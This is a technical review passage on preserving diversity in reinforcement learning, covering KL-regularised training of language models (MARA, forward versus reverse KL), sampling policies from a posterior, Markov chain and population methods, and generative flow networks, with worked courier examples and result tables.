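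The abstract of the 2026 conference version of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* therefore concludes that the objective itself causes the loss of diversity, whichever algorithm optimises it. That is right when rewards are unequal and β is small, but among solutions with tied rewards the target is only as concentrated as the reference was. The target even makes rare correct answers more common in absolute terms, with B rising from 3 to 9 per cent of trips.

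This matters for a common complaint that language models, given many attempts, solve fewer problems after training than before. With a verifiable reward, the target is more likely than the reference to answer correctly on every problem that the reference sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong. A model that matched the target would therefore do at least as well as the reference on its training problems at any number of attempts. If it does worse, it must have missed the target or been trained without a KL penalty.

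### Raising the reward of rare answers

To get an even spread over good answers, GX-Chen and colleagues change the rewards. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), adds a few steps to each round of training:

1. Sample a batch of answers and score them as usual.
2. Among the answers whose reward reaches a chosen threshold, pick the one that the reference model finds most likely. This is the anchor.
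3. Replace the reward of every answer above the threshold with the anchor's reward plus β × ln(reference probability of the anchor / reference probability of the answer).
4. Leave the other rewards alone, and update the model on the new ones.

The adjustment exactly cancels the differences in reference probability among good answers. For the courier with β at 0.1 and a threshold of 0.9, A is the anchor and keeps its reward of 1. B's reward rises to 1 + 0.1 × ln(0.30/0.03), or 1.23, and C's to about 1.01. In the new target, A, B and C each have a probability of one third, and D has almost none. With β at 0.001, B's reward rises to only 1.002.

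MARA ignores differences in reward above the threshold, so C now counts as much as A. It also gives the largest increase to the answers that are least likely under the reference. This helps unusual correct solutions, but it equally helps odd wrong answers that pass the automatic check.

GX-Chen and colleagues first tested MARA by asking the language model Qwen2.5-3B for a random integer, 1 or 2, and rewarding either answer equally if the format was right. With an ordinary KL penalty, all but one of the runs settled on a single answer, usually 1, which the untrained model already preferred. With MARA, many runs gave the two numbers about equally often and still earned nearly the full reward. The theoretical target for the ordinary runs would have kept the untrained model's ratio of 1s to 2s, so unless that ratio was already extreme, training concentrated the answers more than the theory predicts.

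The second test used open-ended chat, with Qwen3-1.7B as the model and a separate reward model as the judge. The comparison included RLOO, a policy gradient method similar to GRPO. MARA appears twice, because GX-Chen and colleagues ran it with the usual (reverse) KL penalty and with one that measures the divergence in the opposite (forward) direction:

| Method | Reward on test questions | Distinct answers per question | Semantic diversity |
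|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

The standard errors are about 0.1 for the reward and 0.25 for the number of distinct answers, so the reverse-KL version's gain in distinct answers is within the noise. The forward-KL version's lead over RLOO is about twice the uncertainty in the difference. Neither version improved semantic diversity, which measures how far apart the answers are in meaning.

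In the third test, a chemical language model proposed drug molecules, and the researchers counted how many different high-scoring ones it found within a fixed number of evaluations. They added MARA to REINVENT, an established method for this problem. On one of two tasks, the average count rose from 6,569 to 6,834 at a score threshold of 0.80 and from 1,614 to 1,796 at 0.85. On the other, it rose from 5,433 to 5,635 and from 1,098 to 1,235 at the same thresholds. The gains were about 4 to 12 per cent over five runs, and some were smaller than the variation between runs. MARA did not clearly increase the number of structurally distinct groups among the molecules, which hardly changed in most comparisons and fell from 67 to 59 in one.

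### Does the direction of the KL divergence matter?

The usual KL penalty is the reverse KL, which averages over outputs of the policy being trained. The forward KL averages over outputs of the reference or target instead, so it becomes very large if the policy almost never produces outputs that are common under the reference. Textbooks therefore describe minimizing reverse KL as fitting one mode, or peak, of a distribution, and minimizing forward KL as covering all of them.

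GX-Chen and colleagues object that this description applies only when the policy cannot match the distribution. A single bell curve fitted to a distribution with two peaks must either cover one peak or stretch over both. A flexible enough policy can fit both peaks exactly, so the same policy makes the KL divergence zero in both directions.

They add that using forward KL as the penalty, instead of reverse KL, changes the target itself. The optimal probability becomes β × reference probability/(Λ − reward), where Λ (lambda) is the one number above the highest reward that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Outcomes with equal reward still keep their reference ratio, so A remains ten times as likely as B, but near-optimal outcomes become much more likely. With β at 0.01, the courier's target gives C 2.6 per cent, compared with 0.004 per cent under the reverse penalty, and D rises from almost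 nothing to 0.4 per cent. With β at 0.001, the reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the ratio between A and C by about 300, compared with 10^43 under the reverse penalty.

Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, conclude the opposite, that the target is fine and the divergence causes the loss of diversity. Their target is the filtered model, the reference with wrong answers removed and correct ones left in their original proportions. They train a model to match it using a family of divergences that runs from forward KL at a setting of 0 to reverse KL at 1. This differs from adding a forward-KL penalty to the reward. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that the gradient of that penalized objective is not the gradient of a forward KL to any fixed target.

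Kruszewski and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters to prove theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer checks proofs. They used about 10,000 problems for training and 200 others for testing. At a setting of 0.25, the model had the highest pass@256 of all the methods compared, and a better single-attempt success rate than before training. At settings close to 1, it matched ordinary reinforcement learning on single attempts but usually covered fewer problems than at 0.25. The target stayed the same throughout, so this is good evidence that the divergence can matter. But the standard GRPO runs had no KL penalty, and GRPO with a strong penalty also preserved much of its coverage, which fits GX-Chen and colleagues' view that the strength of the penalty matters.

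Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, tested something different again. They first find the training problems that the model already solves in most of eight attempts. On those, they drop the reward and use a forward-KL term to keep the model close to correct answers that it gave before training. On harder problems they use the reward alone, with no penalty. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained to write database queries in SQL:

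| Method | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, pass@16 | Mathematics, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 75.0 | 93.2 | 60.4 |
| GRPO | 67.7 | 80.6 | 52.4 |
| Reverse KL | 71.8 | 80.6 | 48.5 |
| Forward KL | 71.6 | 85.7 | 61.0 |

The direction of the KL made no difference on Bird, the query test closest to the training data. Forward KL did better on Spider, a less similar query test, and on mathematics, which was not part of the training. These results are strong evidence that the method prevents forgetting. They are weaker evidence that the direction matters, because the model also rehearsed its own correct answers, and that alone may explain much of the gain.

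Many experiments may not have used the KL direction they name. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) shows that the KL term in GRPO correctly estimates the size of the reverse KL but gives the wrong gradient for reducing it. For each piece of text, the average gradient is that of a forward KL. GRPO runs with a "reverse-KL" penalty are therefore poor evidence about reverse KL.

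### Binary rewards and a target out of reach

Dymetman (2026), who also co-wrote Kruszewski and colleagues' paper, explains in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* why a reverse-KL objective might miss its target when rewards are only 0 or 1. As β falls to zero, the target of the usual KL penalty approaches the filtered model. But the reverse KL to the filtered model itself is infinite for any policy that ever gives a wrong answer. Standard language models give every possible text a nonzero probability, so this divergence is infinite for all of them and cannot rank one above another. The forward KL to the filtered model is finite and can be used to rank them.

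Dymetman also works out how often the target is correct. If the reference is right with probability a, a target that is right with probability μ (mu) requires

1/β = ln(μ/(1 − μ)) + ln((1 − a)/a)

For the target to be right 90 per cent of the time, β has to be 0.23 if the reference is right 10 per cent of the time and 0.45 if the reference is right half the time. With β at 0.001, the target is almost never wrong, even on problems the reference solves once in a million attempts.

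A real model may be unable to reach such a target, and the objective then favours accuracy over variety. Suppose the reference is right 10 per cent of the time and gives one particular correct answer once in a thousand attempts. With β at 0.001, a model that always repeats that answer scores 1 − 0.001 × ln(1000), or about 0.993. A model that keeps the reference's proportions among correct answers has a smaller penalty, but it scores higher only if it is right at least 99.5 per cent of the time. With β at 0.1, it needs to be right only about a third of the time to score higher.

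Dymetman demonstrates the effect with sequences of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2, that count as correct if the first and last match. The trained model's last symbol depends only on the middle one, so the model cannot reproduce the filtered model's distribution. With β at 0.2, it produced 000, 111 or 222 in 97 per cent of cases, whereas the filtered model gives almost half its probability to the other six correct sequences. With β at 0.1, the trained model produced 000 alone 97 per cent of the time.

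The same limited model avoided this collapse when it was fitted to the filtered model by forward KL, but it stayed varied mainly by continuing to make mistakes. It was correct only 39 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent for the reference.

GX-Chen and colleagues' argument assumes that the policy can match the target and that training finds the match. The first assumption fails in Dymetman's example, and a second version of the experiment casts doubt on the other. In that version, the model could represent the filtered model exactly, but training with a small β still collapsed. Starting from a solution found with a larger β greatly reduced the collapse, so the path of training also mattered. As future work, Kruszewski and colleagues suggest a similar test for language models, in which training would begin near forward KL and move gradually towards reverse KL. If the final model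 kept more variety than one trained near reverse KL from the start, the path would be at least partly responsible.

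## How can sampling recover a distribution over successful policies?

A sampler can draw whole policies at random, choosing better ones more often. It sets their probabilities with the exponential formula behind entropy bonuses, applied to complete policies instead of single outcomes. The probability of drawing a successful policy then depends on the scale of the rewards and on how policies are counted. The most developed method of this kind, by Tolpin, learns something different from the distribution it is meant to approximate.

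### The policy posterior

Tolpin gives each deterministic policy π the probability

P(π) ∝ exp(J(π))

where J(π) is the policy's expected return, with episodes cut off after a fixed number of steps. In Bayesian statistics, a posterior is a starting distribution updated by evidence. Here exp(J) does the work of the evidence, and the starting distribution, called the base measure, counts every deterministic policy once. Liu, Ramachandran and colleagues (2017), in *Stein Variational Policy Gradient*, and Tolpin and Dobkin (2021), in *Bob and Alice Go to a Bar*, had already written the formula with an explicit prior, which can favour some policies in advance.

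Tolpin's formula has no separate temperature, but multiplying every reward by 10 has the same effect as a temperature of 0.1. The courier has eight policy tables, two for each route, so each route has the same probability under the posterior as under the entropy formula.

### Committing or redrawing

The two approaches differ when a state can recur, as at the barrier. There, the courier either goes and earns 1 or waits and earns nothing. The only two deterministic policies are always going, which has weight e, and always waiting, which has weight 1, so the posterior picks "go" with probability e/(1 + e), or about 0.73.

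An agent trained with an entropy bonus at temperature 1 goes only 55 per cent of the time. Under that objective, the value V of standing at the barrier includes future bonuses and satisfies

V = ln(exp(V/2) + exp(1))

which gives V ≈ 1.60. Waiting is therefore worth V/2, or 0.80, because half the time the courier will be back at the barrier and can collect another bonus for choosing at random. Going is ahead by only 0.2 instead of 1.

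If 90 per cent of waits left the courier at the barrier, the entropy-regularised probability of going would fall to 22 per cent. The posterior would still give 73 per cent, since a courier committed to waiting earns nothing however long the wait lasts. Tolpin describes the difference this way: the posterior commits the courier to one policy, while entropy regularisation redraws the action at each visit. In the original example, the average returns are close, at 0.73 for the committed courier and 0.71 for the entropy-regularised one, because a courier who redraws may wait once and still go the next time.

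### Why inferring trajectories favours risk

Many earlier methods infer a trajectory instead of a policy. They treat an episode as a success with probability proportional to exp(return), then infer which states and actions are likely given success. When the environment involves chance, this changes what the agent prefers.

Suppose a shortcut through a yard earns the courier 1.9 if the gate is open, which is half the time, and nothing otherwise. Its expected return is 0.95, slightly below the 1.0 that the road always earns. The policy posterior takes the exponential of the expected return, so the shortcut has weight exp(0.95), or 2.59, and the road has exp(1.0), or 2.72. Trajectory inference takes the exponential of each outcome before averaging, so the shortcut's weight is the average of exp(1.9) and 1, or 3.84, and the courier takes it 59 per cent of the time. With rewards ten times larger,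 the posterior gives the road a probability of 62 per cent and the shortcut 38 per cent, while trajectory inference gives the shortcut 99.98 per cent.

Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, warns that such an agent may take extremely risky actions if they have some chance of a high reward. Given that the trip succeeded, the gate was probably open, and the agent acts as if it could arrange that. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes this optimism as an artifact of exact inference. To remedy it, Levine allows only inferred trajectories that follow the environment's real probabilities, which leads back to the entropy-regularised objective. Tolpin avoids the problem by never inferring what the environment did.

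### Building policies one step at a time

Eight policies are few enough to list, but a four-by-four grid with four moves in each square already has over a billion. Sequential Monte Carlo approximates a distribution with a small population of weighted samples, called particles, which it extends one step at a time. In the variational version, introduced by Naesseth, Linderman and colleagues (2017) in *Variational Sequential Monte Carlo*, the algorithm also learns how to propose good extensions. Tolpin adapts it so that each particle is a partly completed policy. One pass, or sweep, works as follows:

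1. Ten particles start in the initial state with no actions filled in.
2. A particle that reaches a new state draws an action from a neural network, the proposal, and remembers it. If the particle returns to that state, it repeats the action, so it always follows a single deterministic policy.
3. The environment responds. Two particles that take the same action in the same state, both for the first time or both for the second, get the same result.
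4. The algorithm multiplies each particle's weight by exp(reward). On a first visit, it also divides by the probability that the network gave the chosen action and by the number of available actions.
5. If the weights have become too uneven, the algorithm resamples. It copies heavy particles, drops light ones and makes the weights equal again.
6. The average weights from all the steps, multiplied together, estimate the sum that makes the posterior's probabilities add up to 1. Training adjusts the network to raise the logarithm of this estimate.

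The division in step 4 corrects for how often the network proposes each action. Suppose the network proposes going at the barrier 80 per cent of the time. A particle that goes has weight e × 0.5/0.8, or 1.70, and one that waits has weight 0.5/0.2, or 2.5. Going therefore contributes 0.8 × 1.70 = 1.36 to the average weight and waiting contributes 0.2 × 2.5 = 0.5, which again gives 73 per cent for going. If the network proposed going 73 per cent of the time, every particle would have the same weight, 1.86, and the logarithm in step 6 would be at its highest on average. Training increases this logarithm, which moves the network's proposals towards the posterior.

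Resampling matters in long episodes because, without it, the weights of different particles diverge exponentially with the length of the sequence, as *Auto-Encoding Sequential Monte Carlo* (2017) explains. But resampling also removes variety, because the surviving particles may all descend from a few ancestors. *Sampling-based Model Predictive Control as Sequential Monte Carlo Inference* (Garrett, Yan and Kingston, 2026) shows this in a planner that samples sequences of actions, not policies. The planner's 1,024 particles spread out over several routes through a grid of obstacles, then increasingly concentrated on one. Tolpin's method uses ten particles, which can hold even fewer alternatives, so the network has to retain the variety over 50,000 sweeps.

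Making all particles share the environment's random draws keeps a particle from winning merely because it was lucky. Tolpin tested this on a small slippery grid where the agent starts next to a swamp worth −5 and near a goal worth 5. Half of all moves slip sideways, so the safe choice is to step away from the swamp first. With shared draws, the learned policy mostly made the safe choice. When each particle had its own draws, the policy often took the shortest path to the goal and risked the swamp, much as trajectory inference would.

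### The sampler does not always learn the posterior

Tolpin treats the trained network as an approximation to the posterior's probability of each action. The network's probabilities can differ greatly from the posterior's when the environment involves chance. Suppose the depot sends the courier to one of 100 districts at random each morning, and each district has one two-way choice, worth 1 if right and 0 if wrong. A policy is a table of 100 choices, and its expected return is the fraction that are right. Correcting one choice raises that return by 0.01. Under the posterior, each choice is therefore right with probability exp(0.01)/(1 + exp(0.01)), or 50.25 per cent.

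The sampler does much better. All the particles in a sweep share one draw of the environment's luck, so they all go to the same district, where the right choice multiplies a particle's weight by e. The network therefore learns to choose correctly 73 per cent of the time. The sampler and the definition differ because the sampler compares returns within a single draw and then averages over draws, whereas the definition averages returns first. Tolpin proves that training follows an unbiased gradient of the sampler's own objective, apart from the effect of resampling, but this does not show that the objective's optimum is the posterior. The sampler's results are therefore poor evidence about the distribution the theory describes in environments where each state comes up rarely.

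### Results on four problems

Tolpin compares the sampler with soft actor-critic, a standard method that trains one stochastic policy with an entropy bonus. Each method had 25 training runs per problem.

The grid worlds have a goal worth 5, a small penalty per step and a heavy penalty for crossing patches of gravel. With gravel in the centre, the sampler's trajectories ran along the edges on both sides. The published maps average all 25 runs, so they do not show whether each run kept both routes. Soft actor-critic sometimes chose moves into the outer wall, which usually leave the agent in place and let it collect another entropy bonus. The sampler avoided these moves because a particle that chooses one must repeat it until it happens to slip sideways.

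Blackjack has a known best strategy, with an expected return of −0.06 per hand. Multiplying the rewards by 10 or 100 makes the sampler comparable with soft actor-critic at a lower temperature:

| Temperature | Sampler | Soft actor-critic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.19 | −0.32 |
| 0.1 | −0.14 | −0.15 |
| 0.01 | −0.12 | −0.08 |

The sampler did better at temperature 1, but soft actor-critic came closer to the optimum at 0.01. The sampler's results varied by about 0.04 between runs, so the difference in the middle row means little. Blackjack also resembles the courier problem with 100 districts. It has a few hundred states, and none comes up in more than a few per cent of hands, so a policy drawn from the exact posterior at the original scale would play almost at random.

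In Triangle Tireworld, an agent drives across a network of roads and gets stuck if it has a flat tyre without a spare. The reward is 10 for reaching the goal and -10 for getting stuck. The table shows how often each method reached the goal in two of the problems. For the sampler, a temperature of 5 means that rewards are multiplied by 0.2.

| Method | Temperature | Problem 1 | Problem 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
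| Sampler | 5 | 57% | 30% |
| Sampler | 1 | 47% | 22% |
| Soft actor-critic | 1 | 58% | 28% |
| Soft actor-critic | 0.2 | 50% | 14% |

Both methods did worse at the lower temperature. Tolpin attributes the sampler's poor results at the original scale to a sharply peaked posterior. But the peak is at the policies with the highest expected return, and scaling up the rewards can never reduce the expected return of a policy drawn from the exact posterior, because that return rises at a rate equal to the variance of J across the posterior. The problem must therefore be in the training or in how the agent acts on what it has learned. The sampler probably settled on a mediocre policy before finding a better one.

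Academic Advising models a student who chooses courses each semester until the programme is complete. The sampler's average return was −65 on the first problem, compared with −49 for soft actor-critic. It was slightly ahead on the second (−99 against −107) and slightly behind on the third (−87 against −84). Its best 5 per cent of episodes were better than those of soft actor-critic on all three problems, but its worst 5 per cent were clearly worse on the first and third. On harder problems, either the runs varied widely or the student kept taking semesters that each lowered the return only slightly, and never graduated. Tolpin claims only that the sampler behaves differently, not that it earns higher returns in general, and these results support that claim.

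### Reward scale and the number of bad policies

The posterior's weight on good policies depends on how many bad ones there are. Suppose 2 policies have a return of 1 and 98 have a return of 0. The good policies have a total weight of 2e, or about 5.4, and the bad ones have 98, so a sample from the posterior is a good policy only about 5 per cent of the time. Multiplying the rewards by 10 gives the good policies over 99 per cent of the weight.

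The number of bad policies usually grows quickly with problem size, so the reward scale has to increase too. As with the temperature of an entropy bonus, a scale large enough to suppress failures may leave little weight on near-optimal policies. The scale doesn't matter in ordinary planning, because multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves the best policy unchanged. Tolpin accepts that the distribution depends on the scale and treats it as part of the problem's specification, a measure of how strongly the agent prefers one policy to another.

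### Counting policies favours short routes

The base measure matters even between policies with the same return. Suppose the city opens a third road that leads straight from the depot to the door and also earns 1.0. A courier who takes it never reaches a fork, so all four tables, one for each combination of fork choices, produce the same trip. Route A has only two tables because it fixes the choice at the north fork. The posterior therefore gives the new road twice the weight of A, and changing the reward scale doesn't alter that ratio. With an entropy bonus at every step, the two would be equally likely.

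In general, each additional state that a route passes through divides its weight by the number of actions available there. Tolpin's algorithm does the same in step 4. In a grid with four moves, one extra square lowers a route's weight as much as losing ln 4, or 1.39, units of return. That is large compared with a goal reward of 5 and an explicit step penalty of 0.1.

A designer could instead start from a distribution that counts each distinct behaviour once, but this requires a rule for deciding when two behaviours are the same. Tolpin notes that spaces with infinitely many policies always need an explicitly chosen base measure.

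### Choices that belong together

Tolpin does not execute policies drawn whole. In each state, the agent draws an action from that state's probabilities alone, which can combine parts of different policies into one that none of them contains. Suppose the courier's rewards are multiplied by 100, so that almost all the weight is on routes A and B. Four tables then have equal probability:

| Depot | North fork | South fork | Route |
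|---|---|---|---|
| north | left | left | A |
| north | left | right | A |
| south | left | left | B |
| south | right | left | B |

Every one of these policies delivers on time. But if the courier draws each action separately, the chance of going south is one half and the chance of then turning right at the south fork is one quarter, so one parcel in eight never arrives. The right turn comes from a policy whose choice at that fork has no effect on its reward, because it never goes south. Tolpin calls the policy that draws each action separately the "optimal stochastic policy under preference uncertainty", yet here it loses parcels that every policy in the posterior would deliver, and larger rewards do not help.

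The trained network avoids this failure because it learns about a fork only from particles that reach it. However, it draws a new action each time the agent returns to a state, so the agent doesn't commit to its first choice. At the barrier, a courier who draws "go" with probability 0.73 at each visit has an expected return of 0.84, whereas one who draws a whole policy from the posterior has 0.73. Redrawing helps here, but the agent is no longer sampling from the posterior. To sample from it, the agent could remember its first choice in each state, as the particles do in training. Tolpin mentions a drawback, which is that the agent can get stuck repeating a remembered action that achieves nothing.

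### Markov chain methods

The Metropolis–Hastings algorithm is an older way to sample policies. It starts from one policy and repeatedly proposes a random change. In its simplest form, it always accepts a change that raises the policy's weight, and it accepts a change that lowers the weight with probability equal to the new weight divided by the old one. After enough steps, the share of time it spends at each policy matches that policy's share of the total weight.

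*Bayesian Policy Search for Stochastic Domains* (Tolpin, Zhou and Yang, 2020) explains why this is difficult when the environment involves chance. The algorithm needs exp(J), but a simulation gives only a noisy estimate of J, and the exponential of a noisy estimate is too high on average. For the shortcut through the yard, estimates of exp(J) from single trips average 3.84 instead of 2.59, the same error that makes trajectory inference favour risk. *Black-Box Policy Search with Probabilistic Programs* (van de Meent, Paige and colleagues, 2015) had avoided this problem by using gradients to fit an adjustable distribution. Tolpin and colleagues instead made the weight proportional to the expected reward minus a known lower bound, which a single simulation can estimate without bias.

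A linear weight separates policies only weakly, and it depends on the bound. With a bound of −1, the 2 good policies among 100 have only 4 per cent of the weight. Tolpin and colleagues compensated by lowering the temperature from 100 to 0.001. On two planning problems, the expected reward rose and then levelled off as the samples gathered around the best policy. This suited their aim of finding one policy. *Inferring the Optimal Policy using Markov Chain Monte Carlo* (2019) also lowers the temperature after every step, so that the chain eventually stops leaving the optimum.

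*CAMEO* (Alami Chehboune, Llorente and colleagues, 2022) used a similar chain to collect many good policies. The basic version solved two standard control problems with a small neural network, but the networks it kept were highly correlated, largely because many were rescaled copies of one another. On two grid problems with little feedback before the goal, the agent got stuck repeating one action. The researchers therefore added a prior that discourages large network weights and a curiosity bonus for states that a second network fails to predict. The chain then solved both grid problems, and 100 of its policies took a variety of paths, though the shortest paths were the most common.

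The bonus makes the result harder to interpret because the second network keeps learning. The weight of each policy therefore changes as the chain runs, and the final collection is not a sample from any fixed posterior. The target also averages exp(return). Among policies with the same expected return, this generally gives more weight to those whose returns vary more, which conflicts with Alami Chehboune and colleagues' statement that the most probable policy is the optimal one with the least variance.

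### Populations that push apart

Liu and colleagues approximate the same kind of posterior for neural networks by training a population of them together. Each network follows a weighted average of the reward gradients of similar networks, plus a force that pushes it away from those networks. Without that force, the population would collapse onto local peaks of the posterior. They measured similarity by the distance between network weights and used the variety mainly to explore, selecting the agent with the best average return at the end of training.

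The rescaled copies in *CAMEO* show that the distance between two networks' weights is a poor measure of how differently they behave. In *Learning Robot Policies from Sparse Success Signals*, Zheng, Vasile and colleagues (2026) instead compare the actions that two networks choose for the same observations. They trained 64 policies for a small drone, rewarding each flight by how comfortably it met a formal description of the task. In one task, the drone could take either of two valid routes. Both routes remained in the population in all six training runs, with an average of 34 policies taking one and 30 taking the other.

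This is direct evidence that such a population can keep two solutions. It does not show that the repelling force was responsible, because Zheng and colleagues did not check how 64 separately trained policies would split. In their other tasks, 64 policies succeeded more often than one. For example, the success rate rose from zero to 88 per cent in a task where the drone had to visit places in order and on time. But the population used 64 times as many simulated flights, and the researchers chose its best member for the final test.

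### Uncertainty that more data would remove

Other researchers use "posterior" for a distribution over what the best policy might be, given limited knowledge of the environment. *Bayesian learning of the optimal action-value function in a Markov decision process* (Guo, Ho and Singh, 2025) starts with a prior over the optimal action values, which are the expected returns from taking each action and behaving optimally afterwards. Each observed reward rules out some values, because the value of an action must equal its expected reward plus the expected value of the best action available next. The agent uses sequential Monte Carlo to sample a set of values consistent with what it has seen, then acts as if they were true.

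Guo and colleagues' distribution, unlike Tolpin's, is spread out because the agent is uncertain which policy is best. A courier new to the city might have a 30 per cent chance of choosing route C because it could turn out to be the fastest. Once the courier knows that C earns 0.9 and A earns 1.0, that chance falls to zero. In Tolpin's posterior, the returns are already exact and the weights depend only on how close they are, so C keeps its share however well the courier knows the city. When A and B are known to be equal, Tolpin's posterior gives them equal weight, but Guo and colleagues' agent needs a separate rule to choose between them.

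Random choice is also a way to explore. An agent that is unsure which route is best can act on a random sample from its beliefs and learn from trying a route that may be worse. This is Thompson sampling, and Tolpin describes acting from the policy posterior as a form of it. But the policy posterior treats the returns as known, so a courier who takes route C gets 0.1 less return and learns nothing.

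Masini, Viscardi and Baccini (2026), in *Full Bayesian Reinforcement Learning via LF-IBIS*, combine the two kinds of spread. They sample possible environments given the data and compute the best policy for each one under an objective that includes an entropy bonus. As data accumulate, the sampled environments become more alike and so do their policies. But the entropy bonus keeps each policy's choice of actions partly random, even when the environment is fully known.

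## How can a model be trained to produce outcomes in proportion to their reward?

Tolpin's sampler draws whole policies. A more modest aim is to train one stochastic policy that produces each outcome in proportion to its reward, so that an outcome with twice the reward appears twice as often. Generative flow networks and inverse probability scaling both aim for this. FlowRL adapts flow networks to language models, but its target is closer to that of an ordinary KL penalty.

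### Flows through a network

Bengio, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Flow Network based Generative Models for Non-Iterative Diverse Candidate Generation*, proposed generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, partly for designing molecules. The model builds a molecule one block at a time and receives a positive reward when it finishes. Imagine water that enters at the empty starting state and runs through partly built molecules to finished ones. Two conditions must hold:

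1. The flow into every partly built molecule equals the flow out of it.
2. The flow into every finished molecule equals its reward.

The model chooses each step with a probability equal to that step's share of the flow leaving the current state. The total flow, Z, is the sum of all the rewards. Working forward from the start, Bengio and colleagues prove that the model passes through any state with probability equal to that state's flow divided by Z. The model therefore produces any given finished molecule with probability equal to that molecule's reward divided by Z.

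Training is difficult when the model can build the same object in more than one way. *Discrete Probabilistic Inference as Control in Multi-path Environments* (Deleu, Nouri and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a network of three objects, one of which can be reached by two paths. For example, suppose each object is an unordered pair of blocks, and each block is red or blue. The model can make the red-blue pair by starting with either colour, but it can make the red-red and blue-blue pairs in only one way each. If every pair earns a reward of 1, the total reward, Z, is 3, and the model should produce each pair a third of the time.

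In one valid flow, 1.5 units go through "red" and 1.5 through "blue". From "red", 1 unit continues to red–red and 0.5 to red–blue, and the flow from "blue" mirrors this. The model thus starts with each colour half the time and repeats it with probability 2/3. Red–blue appears with probability 1/2 × 1/3 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/3.

Ordinary entropy-regularised learning produces different proportions. With an entropy bonus at every step and equal rewards, the optimal policy makes all four paths equally likely, so red–blue, which has two paths, appears half the time and the other pairs a quarter each. Bengio and colleagues prove that methods of this kind generally produce each object in proportion to its reward multiplied by the number of paths to it. A molecule of eight different blocks that could be joined in any order would have 40,320 paths, so large molecules would appear far more often than small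 ones with the same reward.

### The same result from a corrected reward

*Generative Flow Networks as Entropy-Regularized RL* (Tiapkin, Morozov and colleagues, 2023) proves that entropy-regularised learning produces the GFlowNet policy if the designer corrects the reward. The designer chooses a backward policy, which splits each state's incoming flow among the states that lead to it. The agent then receives the logarithm of the backward probability at each step and the logarithm of the object's reward at the end, with the temperature set to 1.

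If the backward policy gives the two paths to red–blue equal probability, the correction subtracts ln 2, or about 0.69, from the reward for each path. This halves each path's weight, so the two together have the same weight as the single path to red–red. An 80–20 split would make one path more common than the other, but the probability of red–blue would still be one third. Deleu and colleagues extend the result to rewards given along the way and to any temperature, provided the correction is multiplied by the temperature.

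Some early comparisons left out this correction. On a test grid with 16 high-reward regions, Bengio and colleagues found that soft actor-critic reached at most 10. Tiapkin and colleagues point out that those runs were therefore trained towards a different distribution. With the correction, an entropy-regularised method learned the grid's distribution faster than three GFlowNet methods that used the same fixed backward policy.

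Language models write from left to right, so there is only one path to each text and no need to correct for multiple paths. But if the outcome of interest is a solution that many texts can express, the solution is overcounted again.

### Proportional and exponential weighting

The courier's four routes earn 1.0, 1.0, 0.9 and 0, for a total of 2.9. Dividing each reward by the total gives the first row below, and the other rows repeat the results of an entropy bonus:

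| Weighting | A | B | C | D | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0 | 0.97 |
| Exponential, temperature 0.1 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.00002 | 0.98 |
| Exponential, temperature 1 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.86 |

Proportional weighting keeps C almost as common as A without losing any parcels. Exponential weighting makes C that common only at a temperature near 1, where one parcel in nine never arrives. The two rules are closely related, since weighting by reward is the same as exponential weighting of the reward's logarithm at temperature 1. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, which is why D disappears. (A GFlowNet works with logarithms, so in practice D would need a tiny positive reward.)

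The disadvantage of proportional weighting is that its results depend on where zero is on the reward scale. If every route earned 1 more, the courier would take D 14 per cent of the time. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't affect exponential weighting, but multiplying every reward by a constant does, although it leaves proportional weighting unchanged.

Random rewards cause a further distortion. Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Distributional GFlowNets with Quantile Flows*, show that a standard GFlowNet then samples in proportion to the exponential of the average log reward, which is lower than the average reward. Suppose the shortcut through the yard earns 1.9 half the time and 0.01 otherwise, while the road always earns 1. A courier sampling in proportion to average reward would take the shortcut 49 per cent of the time, but the GFlowNet takes it 12 per cent of the time. The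 GFlowNet therefore avoids risk, unlike trajectory inference, which favours it.

### When mediocre outcomes are numerous

Even a perfect proportional sampler can spend most of its time on poor outcomes. On Bengio and colleagues' test grid, the agent starts in one corner, increases one coordinate at a time and stops wherever it likes. In one version, every cell earns 0.1, cells near the corners earn an extra 0.5, and a few of those earn a further 2. With the layout that Zhang and colleagues write out and eight cells per side, the target distribution is as follows:

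| Reward of a cell | Cells in two dimensions | Share of samples | Cells in four dimensions | Share of samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 | 4 | 46% | 16 | 7% |
| 0.6 | 12 | 32% | 240 | 25% |
| 0.1 | 48 | 21% | 3,840 | 67% |

The best cells have 26 times the reward of the worst in both cases. But in four dimensions, two thirds of the samples go to the worst cells because there are so many of them.

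Raising every reward to a power fixes this. Squaring the rewards gives the best cells in four dimensions 46 per cent of the samples, and the fourth power gives them 96 per cent. Like a lower temperature, it also makes near-optimal outcomes less likely relative to the best ones. Route C is 90 per cent as likely as Route A with the original rewards, but only 66 per cent as likely with the fourth power and 35 per cent with the tenth.

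Bengio and colleagues trained a GFlowNet to design molecules that bind to a protein. They raised each molecule's score to the tenth power, so a molecule with a score of 4 was about a thousandth as likely to be generated as one with a score of 8. During training, the GFlowNet found more than 1,500 different molecular frameworks with scores above 8, while MARS, a Markov chain method, found fewer than 100. The GFlowNet's 1,000 best molecules were also less alike, with an average similarity of 0.44, compared with 0.59 for MARS and 0.62 for PPO, a standard policy gradient method. PPO had an entropy weight of one millionth, so this comparison shows an advantage over ordinary reward maximisation but not over entropy-regularised learning.

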